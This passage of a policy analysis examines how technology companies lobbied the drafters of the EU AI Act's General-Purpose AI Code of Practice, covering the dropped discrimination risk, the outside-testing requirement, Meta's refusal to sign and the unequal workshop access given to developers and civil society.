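How the request reached the chairs is also unclear. Google and Microsoft had sent their papers to national governments. In the week of 20 January 2025, the chairs held workshops with developers and met representatives of those governments. Minutes from that week could show whether the companies raised the point themselves, a government raised it for them, or the chairs had already decided.

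The final Code kept this change. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Discrimination is not one of them, although signatories must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Each signatory defines its own tiers of dangerous capability for each risk. As in California and Illinois, the public record of the drafting can't show where a company will set those tiers.

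Companies got less of what they wanted on outside testing. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, responded to the second draft by objecting to mandatory third-party risk assessments, which it warned could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The final Code still requires independent evaluators to test these models, but it allows exceptions, for example when a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. California's legislators, by contrast, dropped audits completely.

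These two provisions are a small sample, and the investigators chose the first because it supported their case. An analyst who wanted a fair score would need to list every disputed provision in the second draft before looking at the third.

### Industry's complaint that the Code stayed too strict

Technology companies did not behave as if they had won. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. The US government also objected to the Code in a letter to the Commission. Meta was still refusing to sign when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, according to the title of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

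Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how strict the final Code is. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced it in February, months before the text was ready. They suggest that American companies refused to sign partly to show support for their own government. Companies also gain from complaining while a text is still open to change, whether or not they could accept it as written.

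Companies could refuse to sign the Code, which gave them influence that a commenter on an ordinary rule doesn't have. The Commission needed signatures for the Code to look like a success. One civil-society participant told the investigators that officials did not want to give the companies everything, only "enough to get them to sign". When the final text appeared, Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. She was inviting developers to sign at the time, so she had a reason to stress how well the Code suited them.

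The Commission had some leverage over the companies. It could have given the Code general validity across the EU without their agreement, and developers that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was underestimating this leverage. If they were right, officials gave the companies more bargaining power than the law did.

### What counting the participants would have missed

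Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. Google was right about the numbers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and a reported list of those invited to the developers' workshops included 15 American companies, almost half of the invitees. That implies a little over 30 developers, or about 8 percent of the approved organisations. Other businesses and trade associations also took part, so industry's full share was higher, but no public breakdown shows by how much. Someone who saw only the list of participants would probably have thought the process was broad and fairly balanced.

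The record of meetings looks very different. By the end of March 2025 the chairs had held four rounds of workshops for developers, while civil society had one workshop near the end. One policy officer at a small charity and a team from a large developer would each count as one organisation, although only the developer could question the drafters repeatedly. For a process like this, the analyst should record how often each group met the drafters, which version of the text it had seen, and whether the other groups learned what was said.

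Better access doesn't prove that the companies got their way because of it. They had made the same arguments to national governments and in public, and the chairs retained outside testing despite the workshops. The most useful documents to request are the five sets of workshop minutes and any versions of the risk list produced between 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, when discrimination moved from the mandatory group to the optional one.
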